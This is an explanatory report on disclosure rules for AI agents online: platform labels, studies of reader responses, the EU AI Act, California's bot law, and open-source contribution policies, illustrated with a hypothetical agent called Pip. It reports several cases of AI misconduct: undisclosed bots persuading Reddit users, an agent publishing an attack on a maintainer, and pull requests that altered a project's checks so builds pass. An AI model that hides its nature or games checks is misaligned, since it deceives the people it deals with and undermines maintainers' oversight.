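If Joana, a real person, writes her own captions and answers her own messages, but all her photographs show an AI-generated woman, Instagram requires the "AI-generated profile" label. Reddit and X have no reason to apply their account labels, because a human runs the account, although X might tag the individual pictures.

Pip is the opposite case to Joana. If Marta gave Pip an Instagram account with a drawing of a crab as its profile picture, and Pip posted cartoons about spelling all day without supervision, neither Instagram's rule on AI-generated people nor its rule on realistic content would apply. A reader who has learned to look for Instagram's label, and finds none, could easily conclude that a person runs the account. A platform that wants readers to know whether they are talking to software needs an account label, however good its content labels are.

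### How readers respond to a bot label

The largest measured effect of disclosure comes from telephone sales. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to sales calls from either a chatbot or a human worker. An undisclosed chatbot sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling customers at the start of the call that it was a chatbot cut purchases by almost 80%. Customers who were told were more curt and rated the same software as less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

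Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) found a similar effect outside sales. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, almost 700 people played repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well if they cooperate but each can gain by betraying the other. Some played with a person and some with a bot, and the researchers varied what they told participants about their partners. Bots were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, but only when the partners believed they were playing with a human. When participants knew their partner was a bot, many rounds of good behaviour by the bot did not restore this advantage. This is discouraging for operators who hope a labelled agent will win people over through a good record, though a few dozen rounds of a game are weak evidence of what months of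 useful work would do.

Readers seem to mind automation less when they are only taking in information. Edwards, Edwards and colleagues (2014), in *Is that a bot running the social media feed?*, showed people a Twitter page of health information from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Some saw it as a human scientist's page and others as a bot's, and they rated the two about equally credible. The agency's reputation may explain much of the bot's credibility, and most agents have no such institution behind them.

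Experiments on content labels support the same conclusion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. The arguments shifted opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels did not significantly change this effect, even though nearly 95% of the participants who saw a label believed it.

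In two experiments with almost 5,000 people in the US and UK, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that an "AI-generated" label made headlines seem less accurate and made people less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* reports that the effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. It arose largely because participants assumed that an AI had written the whole headline with no human supervision. Marta checks every draft, so readers would be doubting the posts because of an assumption that is wrong in her case, which is another reason to describe her part in the bio.

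In a well-known experiment, researchers at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit, and Social Media Today reports that the bots changed people's minds more often than humans did. None of the accounts had a label, so the experiment doesn't show how much difference one would have made. Users' anger when they found out suggests that they wanted to be told.

These results suggest that a label hurts an agent most when the agent wants something from the reader, such as a purchase or cooperation, and least when it only provides information. An account that recruits, sells to or befriends people therefore has a much stronger reason to hide that it is automated than one that posts weather warnings.

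### Do labels burden only the honest?

The main objection to account labels is that operators who comply may lose readers' trust, while a spammer who ignores the rule loses nothing unless caught. The accounts most likely to mislead people are also the least likely to adopt a voluntary label. If Marta's labelled Pip competes for attention with an unlabelled bot, the rule could even leave readers seeing more dishonest bots.

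A labelling rule makes enforcement simpler because a moderator can act against an account for being automated and unlabelled, without having to show that it is spamming or doing some other harm. Wikipedia's approval rule helped editors in the same way when they blocked TomWikiAssist.

That advantage only applies once somebody has established that an account is automated. TomWikiAssist admitted that it was, but an agent that posts at a human pace and denies being software is much harder to catch, and trying harder to catch such agents leads to mistakes. PPC Land reports that Reddit users worried about false flags and about hostile users reporting people with unpopular views as bots. One user said she lost an Instagram account this way and couldn't get it back even after sending in videos of herself.

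Instagram partly solves the incentive problem by reducing an account's reach when it detects a missing label, but not when the account labels honestly. Reddit and X could copy this by promising that their ranking systems won't push labelled accounts down. That promise wouldn't change how readers react to the label, though, and limiting recommendations would do little to deter an agent that mainly replies under other people's posts, where it already has an audience.

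The more readers believe Reddit's promise that unlabelled accounts are human, the more an undisclosed bot gains from having no label. A platform shouldn't make that promise unless it actively searches for unlabelled bots. Otherwise, it would do better to tell readers that labelled accounts are automated and that unlabelled ones may be too.

Operators of long-lived agents have more to lose from hiding that an account is automated than spammers do. A spammer can replace a suspended account in minutes. If X suspends Pip after two years for hiding that it is a bot, Marta loses its followers and history, and anyone who trusted its posts has reason to wonder what else she concealed.

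## Legal duties to disclose that an account is run by AI

A platform can suspend an undisclosed agent's account, and governments can impose fines, but their laws differ on who has to disclose what. The European Union puts most of the duty on the AI system's supplier. California puts it on the person using a bot, and only if they are trying to deceive someone over a sale or an election. China's rules cover content labelling and bind platforms as well as users.

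To compare these laws, suppose Marta lives in the EU and now has Pip submit small code fixes on GitHub, reply to comments there and on X, and write a blog about software manuals.

### Whom the EU's AI Act binds

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, divides disclosure duties between providers and deployers. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains the two roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and releases it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. Marta, as Pip's operator, is a deployer if she uses Pip professionally, which includes any activity that regularly earns her money. People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no deployer duties.

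GitHub and X are neither providers nor deployers when they only host what Pip posts. The Commission encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels that others have added, but Article 50 doesn't require them to.

The provider of GitHub's Copilot agent is easy to identify because one company offers it as a finished service. Pip's provider is harder to identify. OpenClaw is free software, but that alone doesn't exempt it from Article 50, because the Act's exemption for open-source AI doesn't extend to that article. However, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exempt open-source components that are not AI systems in themselves. The foundation behind OpenClaw could argue that it publishes only a component, since the software can do very little until somebody connects a model to it. The company that supplies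 the model could reply that Article 50 doesn't explicitly cover general-purpose models.

That would leave Marta as the provider, since she combined the two, wrote the persona and put Pip into use. An individual can be a provider, and so can an organisation that builds a system for its own use. Running Pip as a hobby might not exempt her, because the exemption for personal use removes only deployers' duties. It is unclear whether a regulator would apply this reading to someone with one agent on a laptop. Marta would still be wise to follow the provider's disclosure rules, since that mostly means adding a sentence to what Pip writes.

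### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

Under Article 50(1), providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. This duty has applied to both old and new systems since 2 August 2026. Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* stresses that it falls on providers alone, though deployers may have to cooperate for the disclosure to work. If OpenClaw came with an instruction to disclose, Marta could delete that instruction from Pip's files in a few seconds.

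The European Commission lists social media bots and coding agents among the systems covered by the disclosure duty. It expects agents to disclose that they are artificial, as a chatbot would, and also on whose behalf they are acting. If a provider can't tell in advance whether its agent will interact with people, it should build the agent to identify itself wherever such interaction is reasonably likely.

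The EU's AI Act, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 50*, requires only that people are "informed that they are interacting with an AI system". The Commission's guidelines also call for disclosing the person behind the agent, so that people know who delegated authority to it and who is accountable for the consequences. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, presents this further disclosure as a requirement, but a provider could challenge it because the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

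Plainstamp's *EU AI Act Article 50(1)*, a page on a website about disclosure rules, has a notice that covers both points: "Operated by an autonomous AI agent under KS Elevated Solutions LLC." Pip could begin its first comment to each maintainer with "I'm Pip, an AI agent working for Marta", followed by a link to her own account.

Putting this only in Pip's profile would be riskier. The European Commission wants people to be told by their first interaction, in a form they won't easily overlook, and this applies to each new person Pip talks to. A notice in the terms of service or documentation is not enough by itself, and neither is metadata that readers can't see. Calling Pip an "assistant" is too ambiguous, and saying that it "uses LLMs" doesn't make clear that the reader is talking to a machine. One prominent notice is usually enough, but the agent must also disclose what it is whenever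 somebody asks or seems confused.

Providers can omit the notice when it is obvious that people are interacting with an AI. The Commission limits this exception to cases where an average member of the audience would have almost no doubt. A code review chatbot available only to professional developers can qualify. Pip probably can't, because it uses an ordinary GitHub account and anyone can read and answer its comments.

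The duty also covers only direct interaction. If Pip drafts a reply and Marta properly reviews it and sends it herself, the maintainer is dealing with Marta. It isn't enough that she could step in, and approving drafts unread probably wouldn't be enough either.

### Marking and labelling what the agent produces

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. The mark might be a watermark (a hidden pattern in the content) or a note in the file's metadata. Providers must also make sure people can check for it. The mark doesn't have to name Marta, and the Commission says providers should not process information about the content's creator for this purpose.

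The European Commission excludes source code from the marking requirement, including explanatory comments that form an integral part of it, so Pip's code fixes need no mark. Grammar and spelling corrections don't need one either, because they count as standard editing. Pip's replies and blog posts do, because they are ordinary text. Its explanation of a code fix in a pull request probably does too, since it is text for people to read rather than code to run. If Marta is the provider, she can rely on the model company's mark, but she remains responsible for whether it is good enough.

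Legislators delayed only this part of Article 50. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers of systems on the market before 2 August 2026 four extra months to comply, which ended on 2 December 2026.

Article 50(4) separately requires deployers to label certain content for readers, including deep fakes. Realistic AI-generated images of people who don't exist count as deep fakes. If Marta used Pip professionally and gave it a lifelike human face as a profile picture, she would have to say that the face was AI-generated, but she would not have to label a cartoon crab.

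The same paragraph covers text published to inform the public about matters of public interest, such as politics, health, consumer safety or scientific developments open to public debate. Advice on writing clear manuals is unlikely to qualify, but a post about a new law on product safety instructions would. If Marta runs the blog to attract translation clients, she must label that post as AI-generated unless a person has reviewed its substance and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it.

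This review must at least include fact-checking. Correcting the grammar doesn't count, nor does having another AI system check the post. Marta loses the exception if Pip makes substantive changes after she has approved the text. The European Commission also expects the identity and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility to be easy to find, so labeling the post is usually simpler for an operator who wants to stay anonymous.

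Providers and deployers can use a code of practice to show that they comply with the marking and labelling duties. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, independent experts prepared the code and signing is voluntary. The Commission has assessed it as adequate, and companies that don't sign may face more requests for information. But under the Omnibus regulation, such codes have "limited legal effect", and signatories aren't presumed to comply with the law. The code doesn't cover the duty in Article 50(1), so it doesn't specify how an agent should tell people it is AI.

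### Who can enforce Article 50

National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office handles systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group supplies both the model and the system, as well as AI systems built into very large platforms and search engines. Pip combines OpenClaw with someone else's model, so it would normally fall to a national authority.

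Fines can reach €15 million or, for a business, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, the limit is the lower of the two figures. Any fine must be proportionate. Anyone with grounds to think that a provider or deployer has broken the rules can complain to a market surveillance authority. A maintainer who has dealt with an undisclosed agent could therefore complain to the authority as well as to GitHub.

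The Act could still apply to Marta if she moved outside the EU. It covers foreign providers if people use their systems' output in the EU, though the European Commission says incidental or unforeseeable use should not be enough on its own. The labelling duty applies to foreign deployers if they foresee their content reaching the EU, and posting a deep fake on the open internet can meet that test.

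### Do clicks and web requests need a mark?

An agent can influence people without writing anything. It can like posts, follow accounts and vote, and readers may take the totals for human opinion. Chan (2025), in *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50*, argued that the Act probably requires providers to mark these actions too. Chan is a researcher at GovAI, a non-profit that studies how to govern AI, and he was writing before the Commission had published its guidelines. His argument has five steps:

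1. Article 50(2) applies to systems that generate text, images, audio or video. Most current agents are built on models that generate at least text, so it applies to them.
2. It requires providers to mark such a system's "outputs", and actions are outputs. The Act's definition of an AI system gives "decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments" as an example of an output, and a purchase or a like fits that description. The list of examples begins with "such as", so it is not complete. Besides, agents often express their actions as text.
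3. Marking actions would serve the article's purpose of reducing manipulation and misinformation. Platforms could filter or count automated likes, and could report an abusive agent to its provider.
4. Marking is feasible. A web request is structured text, and a provider could add a line such as "AI_generated: True". A browser could give websites a similar signal when an agent moves the cursor or clicks.
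5. Article 50(2) requires marks to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable". Others must therefore be able to verify who made a mark and whether anybody has tampered with it, which providers can achieve with digital signatures.

The European Commission came to the opposite conclusion about actions. Under its guidelines, an action that people are not meant to perceive directly, such as a web request or browser action, is not synthetic content and needs no mark. Any text or image the action produces that people will see does need a mark. For example, Pip's provider must mark a comment Pip writes but not the click that posts it.

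The wording of the law gives the Commission a reasonable case. Article 50(2) begins with systems that generate synthetic "audio, image, video or text content", so it is natural to read "outputs" as meaning that content. Chan's broader definition also covers things that nobody would want to mark, such as the probabilities a model calculates for each possible next word. He concedes this and has to exclude them on grounds of usefulness. An action expressed as text isn't necessarily covered either, because the Commission defines text as something people can read and interpret, and people rarely read web requests.

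But the Commission's test works poorly for likes and votes, because people see the total rise without seeing Pip click. If Marta ran forty Pips and had them all vote for one post, the guidelines wouldn't require any of the votes to be marked. Article 50(1) probably wouldn't help, because it requires a genuine two-way exchange and a vote is hardly that. This is the kind of influence that worried Chan, and the Court of Justice could still prefer his reading. In the meantime, providers can reasonably follow the guidelines.

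Even if Chan is right about the law, marks on actions would have limited effect. Chan acknowledges that anyone who can edit a web request can delete the mark, and that a platform may receive it without showing it to users. Watermarks are a poor substitute because requests are often short and have to follow an exact format. He also expects the label "AI-generated" to become less informative as more of the internet fits that description. Readers would then want to know whose agent was responsible, which Article 50(2) doesn't require a mark to reveal.

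His answer to deletion is that recipients could start refusing unmarked requests. That could work for a bank or an online shop, but would be harder for a public forum, where most requests come from people using ordinary browsers that don't mark them.

### California's bot law

California's SB 1001 has been in force since July 2019. It defines a bot as an online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, not the result of a person. Using one to communicate with somebody in California is unlawful if the user:

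- intends to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity,
- does so to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication, and
- is trying to encourage a commercial purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

A person who uses a bot is protected from liability if they clearly and conspicuously disclose that the account is a bot. The law binds that person and imposes no duty on web hosts or other companies that provide services to platforms. It doesn't require disclosure of who runs the bot.

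SB 1001 covers very little of Pip's work, because Pip's code fixes and most of its comments have nothing to do with sales or elections. Marta could be liable if Pip posed as a customer to recommend her translation service to Californians. If Pip hid that it was a bot and published an attack on a maintainer, as the agent behind crabby-rathbun did, the law would not apply, even if the post did serious damage.

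There is some justification for limiting the law to sales and elections, since the telephone-sales experiment suggests that sellers have an unusually strong reason to hide a bot. The law's definition of a bot is a bigger weakness. If Marta writes half the posts on an account and Pip writes the rest, it is hard to say that substantially all of them come from software, so the account could escape the law altogether.

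SB 1001 has no penalty of its own, so prosecutors would have to use California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Legislators have since proposed a broader duty, including in AB 410, a 2025 bill, so operators should check the current text before relying on SB 1001's narrow duty. A separate law, SB 243, requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI when users could reasonably mistake them for people. It concerns products that offer human-like company, so it does not apply to a bot that fixes manuals.

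### Other American laws and China's labelling rules

Other states have mostly written their laws for businesses dealing with customers. Under Utah's law, as amended in 2025, a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction must disclose it when the customer clearly asks. Members of regulated professions, such as doctors, must disclose it without being asked in high-risk interactions. Maine bars businesses from using a chatbot in a way that would lead a reasonable consumer to think it was human, unless they give clear notice. Neither law requires proof of an intention to deceive, but both have little relevance to unpaid code fixes.

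Colorado's 2024 AI Act, in its original form, went further by requiring businesses to tell consumers that they were interacting with an AI system unless this was obvious, whether or not anything was for sale. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the act. The legislature later postponed it, so an operator should check its current wording and dates.

A Federal Trade Commission rule in force since October 2024 covers some of the activity that Chan wanted providers to mark. It bans buying or selling fake indicators of social media influence, such as followers or views generated by bots. The ban applies when the buyer or seller knows or should know that the indicators are fake, and the indicators misrepresent someone's influence for a commercial purpose. It does not cover forty Pips voting for a post about grammar.

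China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, come closest to covering everything Pip publishes. Companies that offer AI generation services to the public must add visible labels to content that could mislead people, and hidden labels to file metadata. Users who publish AI-generated content must declare it and use the platform's labelling tool. Platforms must check for the hidden labels and add a visible notice. If they find no label but detect other traces of AI generation, they must mark the content as suspected AI.

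If Marta posted Pip's articles on a Chinese platform, she would have to declare them as AI-generated even if she earned nothing from the blog. But this requirement applies to content, so a bot that reposts only human-written news could comply without revealing that software runs the account.

| Law | Who must act | Pip's code fixes | Pip's replies | Pip's blog | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
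| EU, Article 50(1) | Provider, possibly Marta | Disclosure when Pip discusses them with a maintainer | Disclosure at the first interaction with each person | Disclosure if Pip answers readers there | National authorities, or the AI Office in some cases |
| EU, Article 50(2) | Provider, possibly Marta | No mark on the code | Machine-readable mark | Machine-readable mark | The same |
| EU, Article 50(4) | Marta, if her use is professional | Nothing | Usually nothing | Visible label on unreviewed posts of public interest | Usually national authorities |
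| California, SB 1001 | Marta | Nothing | Disclosure, if they would otherwise deceive people over a sale or vote | The same as for replies | State and local prosecutors |
| Utah | Marta, if she sells to consumers there | Nothing | Disclosure if a customer asks | Nothing, unless it is part of a consumer transaction | The state's consumer protection division |
| China's labelling measures | AI service, platform and user | Unclear whether code counts as text | AI content label | AI content label | The internet regulator and other agencies |

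### The free-speech objection

In the United States, the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people say things. It also protects anonymous speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign leaflets as applied to a woman who had handed some out at a public meeting about a school tax.

Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo applied these concerns to bots in their 2019 article *Regulating Bot Speech*. A person can speak through a bot, so the objection doesn't depend on software having rights. Someone might build a bot as satire or art, and disclosing that it is a bot could ruin the effect. Enforcement could also harm people who don't use bots. If the authorities or a platform wrongly suspect an anonymous critic of being a bot, the critic may have to reveal their identity to prove otherwise.

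The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, raised similar objections to early drafts of SB 1001, which would have covered far more bots and made platforms investigate users' reports about them. The final law is narrow largely because legislators removed the platform duties and added the requirements about deception.

The best precedent for supporters of disclosure comes from advertising law. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require factual, uncontroversial information in advertisements if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception. "This account is a bot" seems to meet that test. But in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court ruled against notices that California had required from pregnancy centres, showing that it would not extend *Zauderer* to every factual notice. SB 1001's rule on sales therefore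 looks fairly likely to survive a constitutional challenge. Its rule on elections is less likely to survive one, and a law that required every bot to identify itself, whatever the topic, would be less likely still.

Supporters can also point out that an account label need not name the operator, so requiring one is much less intrusive than the ban in *McIntyre*. This argument would not work for a rule like the European Commission's, which says agents should also disclose whom they act for. It also only partly addresses the worry about human critics, though a law could help them by requiring the government to prove that an account is automated.

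The objection is weaker for autonomous agents than for the simple bots that Lamo and Calo had in mind. Someone who writes a satirical bot's lines can reasonably argue that a label changes their message. If Pip chooses a subject and publishes a post that Marta has never read, it is harder to identify a message of hers that the label distorts. Marta might still be expressing something by releasing an agent with a particular persona, but readers have a stronger interest in knowing that no person checked the words.

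European law also protects freedom of expression, and Article 50 makes some allowance for it. Deep fakes in obviously artistic or satirical works need only a discreet disclosure. Article 50(1) makes no such allowance for AI systems that talk to people, so a satirical agent in the EU must disclose that it is AI unless that is already obvious.

### Enforcement so far

There has been little enforcement so far. By early December 2026, Article 50 had applied for only four months, and the marking duty for older systems for only a few days. SB 1001 has been in force for more than seven years but has led to no well-known prosecution. A prosecutor has to find the bot, identify its user and prove that the user intended to deceive. China's internet regulator has been more active, and in 2025 it made missing AI labels one of the targets of a campaign against AI misuse.

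All these laws are easiest to enforce against companies that regulators can already identify. If a maintainer complains to an authority about pip-corrects and the profile is blank, the authority can't tell who runs the account either, although it has more power to demand records. For now, an operator who hides an agent is probably more likely to lose the account than to pay a fine.

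## Disclosing agent work in open-source projects

Few disclosure laws require Marta to mark Pip's code fixes as AI-written. Whether a maintainer learns that an agent wrote a fix depends mostly on what Marta's software adds to the commit, what she writes in the pull request and what the project's rules require.

### Four traces of an agent

Each commit in a git repository records an author's name and email address, a message and the changes themselves. Git doesn't check the name or the address. It records whatever the author's computer supplies. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, sort the traces that coding agents leave into four types:

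| Trace | What a maintainer would see | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated bot account | The tool's own name and address as the commit's author | OpenHands | A search finds only identities the searcher already knows |
| Signature in the commit message | "Generated by Replit", or an attribution trailer (a closing line that names a tool or co-author) | Replit, Claude Code | Users can switch it off or delete it |
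| Suffix on a human author's name | A developer's name followed by "(aider)" | Aider | Developers can leave it out |
| Configuration files alone | Settings or instructions for an agent in the project, but almost no commits that mention it | GitHub Copilot, Cursor | The file doesn't show which changes the agent wrote, if any |

Pip has its own account, pip-corrects, but a search for bot accounts would miss it because it isn't on any list of known agents. Unless Marta sets Pip up to sign its commits, they look like commits from any developer with an unusual username.

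Configuration files reveal even less about a particular change. The `AGENTS.md` in a project's repository holds instructions for any agent working on the project, unlike the file of the same name in Pip's workspace. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) found `AGENTS.md` or the similar `CLAUDE.md` in 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active GitHub repositories. A maintainer can't infer from such a file that an agent wrote a given pull request.

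### What a search for bot accounts misses

Khosravani and Mockus looked for these traces in the December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026 snapshots of World of Code, an archive that indexes more than 180 million git repositories. They looked up known author addresses, searched commit messages and author names for telltale text, and listed the projects with agents' configuration files. They counted commits found by two methods only once.

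The October 2025 snapshot included 850,157 identified commits involving Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Searching for its bot account recovered only 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. Nearly all the others had a human author and a signature in the commit message. The account's share was about the same in the April 2026 data, at 4.0%.

Any count of agents based on accounts could therefore be far too low. The shortfall differs between tools, so multiplying the count by 30 wouldn't correct it. Devin, another coding agent, commits under its own account, and the same kind of lookup found 215,998 of its commits. Comparing only accounts would make Devin look more than seven times as active as Claude Code, although Claude Code had left about four times as many traceable commits.

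Counting pull requests instead can also mislead. Khosravani and Mockus compared their census with AIDev, a dataset of pull requests by agents. AIDev contains 814,522 pull requests by OpenAI's Codex and 5,137 by Claude Code, but the census found only 843 commits by Codex. Khosravani and Mockus attribute much of the difference to squash merging, in which a project combines all the commits in a pull request into one when accepting it, which can erase the agent's name. A maintainer who searches only the project's final history may wrongly conclude that no agent has contributed.

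They checked their methods by labelling 495 results by hand. All the sampled account matches were correct. Message signatures were right 75% of the time in the October 2025 data and 90.5% in the later data. Searches of author names did slightly better than signatures in the first period and slightly worse in the second. One name pattern wrongly matched people named Claude. The 75% figure comes from 80 commits by several agents, so it can't be used to correct the Claude Code total precisely. But even if a quarter of the commits found only by signature were false matches, the account lookup would still have found less than 5% of the real ones.

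The larger unknown is how many agent commits leave no trace. Khosravani and Mockus therefore call their total a lower bound, although false matches inflate it. A trace also doesn't show how independently the agent worked. A developer who watches every change Claude Code makes can leave the same commit trailer as one who lets it run overnight.

Project rules also affect which traces of agent work survive. Among repositories whose agent instructions include rules on commit messages, Zarzycki found that 7.5% prohibit crediting an AI, while only 59 repositories require it. Rules on pull request descriptions more often require disclosure (5.8%) than prohibit it (1.9%). These percentages are rough because language models classified the statements, and a human reviewer often disagreed with them about a statement's topic. Two projects that use agents equally could have very different commit histories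 if one bans crediting an AI in commit messages.

The pull request description is the safest place for Marta to disclose the agent's work, because the reviewer will read it before deciding and squash merging doesn't remove it from the pull request's page. She can also add a commit trailer if the project allows one.

### How often contributors disclose

Researchers have counted disclosures of agent use in samples of pull requests, but nobody knows what share of contributors who use agents disclose it, because that would require knowing everyone who used one.

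Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub repositories for pull requests that maintainers marked as "slop" or something similar in the title or a label. They found 1,786, seven of which disappeared before they could be read. In the rest, 13.9% of contributors disclosed AI use at the start, 1.6% did so after a maintainer asked, and 84.5% never did.

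The sample includes only pull requests that maintainers disliked. It leaves out contributors who disclosed an agent's work and had it accepted without complaint, so the 13.9% doesn't represent agent users in general. The 84.5% may include people who had used no AI and so had nothing to disclose. Most contributors may never have been asked, so the 1.6% isn't a response rate. The pull requests came from 76 repositories, two of which supplied about 42% of the sample, but excluding those two changed the disclosure figures by less than 2.2 percentage points.

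Whether a project asks contributors to disclose AI use may strongly affect how often they do. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (Li, Chase and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 quantum computing projects with 8 mainstream scientific Python projects from January to September 2026. In the median quantum project, 0.43% of pull requests disclosed AI use, compared with 4.56% in the median mainstream project. All eight mainstream projects had a pull request template that asked for disclosure, but only three of the quantum projects did. The gap may therefore reflect the templates more than the amount of AI use, though with so few projects, other differences between the groups could also explain it.

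One person can account for most of a project's disclosures. In one project, half of the commits in 2026 carried a disclosure, but one maintainer wrote 1,107 of those 1,145 commits. In a separate survey of people who use or develop quantum software, 715 of 917 said they used AI for quantum tasks. Those tasks included reading papers, so the survey doesn't measure how much AI-assisted work goes undisclosed, but it suggests that 0.43% is a small fraction of actual use.

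*Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers the broadest range of project types among these samples. It found visible signs of AI involvement in 8.4% of 23,237 pull requests across 48 repositories, or 7.0% on a stricter test. The signs included trailers that a tool may add by default, so the figure measures how often AI use is visible, not how often people decide to disclose it. ClickHouse, a database project, had signs in 68.8% of its sampled pull requests, and excluding it also lowers the overall 8.4% rate to 7.0%. The researchers chose the repositories by hand to cover different kinds of project, so these overall rates are not estimates for GitHub as a whole.

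They also declined to infer AI use from coding style, poor quality or a reviewer's suspicion. Even searching for AI vocabulary would have misled them, since 40.2% of the pull requests contained it, often because the project was about AI.

### Project policies and the reasons for them

*To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) studied 67 open-source projects and communities with written rules on AI contributions. Fourteen mainly prohibited such contributions, 40 allowed them under AI-specific conditions, and 13 relied on the same quality standards for everyone. These numbers don't show how common each policy is, because the sample was limited to projects with rules. The rules are as of February 2026, so an operator should read a project's current version.

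Some projects ban AI-generated contributions, usually because of copyright. QEMU, which emulates computer hardware, declines them because the legal status of a model's output is unsettled. NetBSD, an operating system, presumes such code to be "tainted" and requires its core team's written approval before anyone commits it. Testing can't settle the copyright question, because code that works may still have an unclear origin. A ban saves maintainers from arguing about each case, but it shuts out useful work and depends heavily on contributors' honesty.

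Some projects have narrower bans. Raskin and colleagues report that pip-tools objects to automatic submission and that Hugging Face's transformers project doesn't allow AI for a first contribution. Marta can't satisfy either rule by checking that Pip's code is correct. She also needs to check the hosting site's rules, because Codeberg, a rival to GitHub, goes further and bans AI-generated contributions in its terms of service.

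The maintainers of Spec Kit, a software development toolkit, require contributors to disclose any AI assistance so that reviewers know how much scrutiny to apply. The rule is easy to follow but, like account labels, can put honest contributors at a disadvantage. Some projects try to reassure contributors by stating in the same rule that they don't object to AI tools.

Maintainers want a human contributor who can explain the change, respond in review, and fix the code later. CloudNativePG, which runs databases on clusters of computers, holds the human contributor solely responsible and never accepts "The AI generated it" as an answer. The typescript-eslint project doesn't want its reviewers to supervise a contributor's AI, such as Claude, through review comments.

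This rule can exclude autonomous agents even from a project that permits AI. Pip could explain its change fluently, but Marta has to understand it herself. If she doesn't read the code, Pip can't contribute.

Many projects have no AI-specific rule. Yang and colleagues started with GitHub's 800 most-starred repositories, excluded those without code, and found explicit AI rules in only 37 projects. Where a project has no such rule, Marta still has to follow its contribution guide, and GitHub's terms still make her responsible for Pip's account.

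### Should maintainers judge only the code?

Other projects have decided not to treat AI separately. The maintainers of Oh My Zsh, a set of tools for the command line, write that they are "not interested in policing tooling". At curl, a program for transferring data, contributors have the same licensing and quality obligations whether or not they use AI. On this view, maintainers should judge a contribution by its quality, regardless of who wrote it or how much effort it took. They also don't have to guess who used which tools.

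Li and colleagues come close to this position. They recommend accepting contributions based on their quality and the evidence that they work, but also want contributors to record which AI tools they used. Reviewers then know what to look into if a tool turns out to have caused a problem.

The main difficulty is that someone has to review a pull request before knowing whether it's any good, and agents reduce the work of writing one much more than the work of checking it. A polished description and a set of tests used to be evidence that somebody had put in some work, but an agent can produce both for a change that doesn't work as described. Maintainers may also spend time on a newcomer's first patch because that person could become a colleague. Correcting an agent's patch doesn't train another maintainer, though it may improve the agent's notes.

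Judging only the code works well for a spelling correction, which a reviewer can check in seconds. It works less well for a thousand-line feature that someone will have to maintain for years, and it can't resolve QEMU's concern about copyright.

Gao and colleagues propose matching the evidence to the risk of each change. In their prototype, documentation changes are low risk, core program logic is high risk, and changes to authentication or the build process are critical. They tested it with 15 participants who reviewed sample changes with help from AI agents. Reviewers identified the project's risk level correctly in 37 of 38 reviews with the structured evidence, compared with 15 of 37 with ordinary materials. But the structured evidence included a risk summary, so the experiment mainly shows that reviewers used the information they received, not that they caught more bad code.

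### The cost of accusing a person

Maintainers often act on appearance alone. Raskin and colleagues found 117 pull requests for which a maintainer's only stated reason was that the work looked AI-generated. They acknowledge that some work labelled slop may have come from inexperienced people. Only 4.1% of contributors in the whole sample protested, but this is weak evidence that the labels were right, since a newcomer who feels insulted may leave without protesting.

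Suppose, as an invented example, that agents wrote 20 of 100 pull requests with no disclosure, and that a maintainer spots 80% of those but also suspects 10% of the human ones. The maintainer will suspect 16 agent pull requests and 8 human ones, so a third of the suspicions will be wrong. When most contributors are human, even a maintainer who is fairly good at spotting agents can wrongly suspect many people.

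The accusation is also public, and a "slop" label can stay attached to someone's username for years, where an employer might find it. That person may have written every line of the code and used a model only to improve the English in the description. The project can also lose a future maintainer through a false accusation. Quietly closing the pull request on other grounds does much less harm if the author turns out to be human.

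### What to do with an undisclosed contribution

Ines maintains a library that reads dates. A month-old account with a blank profile sends her a 200-line change with an immaculate description and no mention of AI. She can usually deal with it without deciding who wrote it:

1. **Read the change before running it.** Ines looks for new dependencies, binary files and edits to the automated checks. Raskin and colleagues found pull requests that had altered or removed a project's checks to make the build pass. If she sees something like this, she should treat it as a security problem whoever sent it.
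2. **Check the project's rules.** If they don't require disclosure, the author hasn't broken one by saying nothing. If they do, Ines should find out whether the contribution guide or template made this clear.
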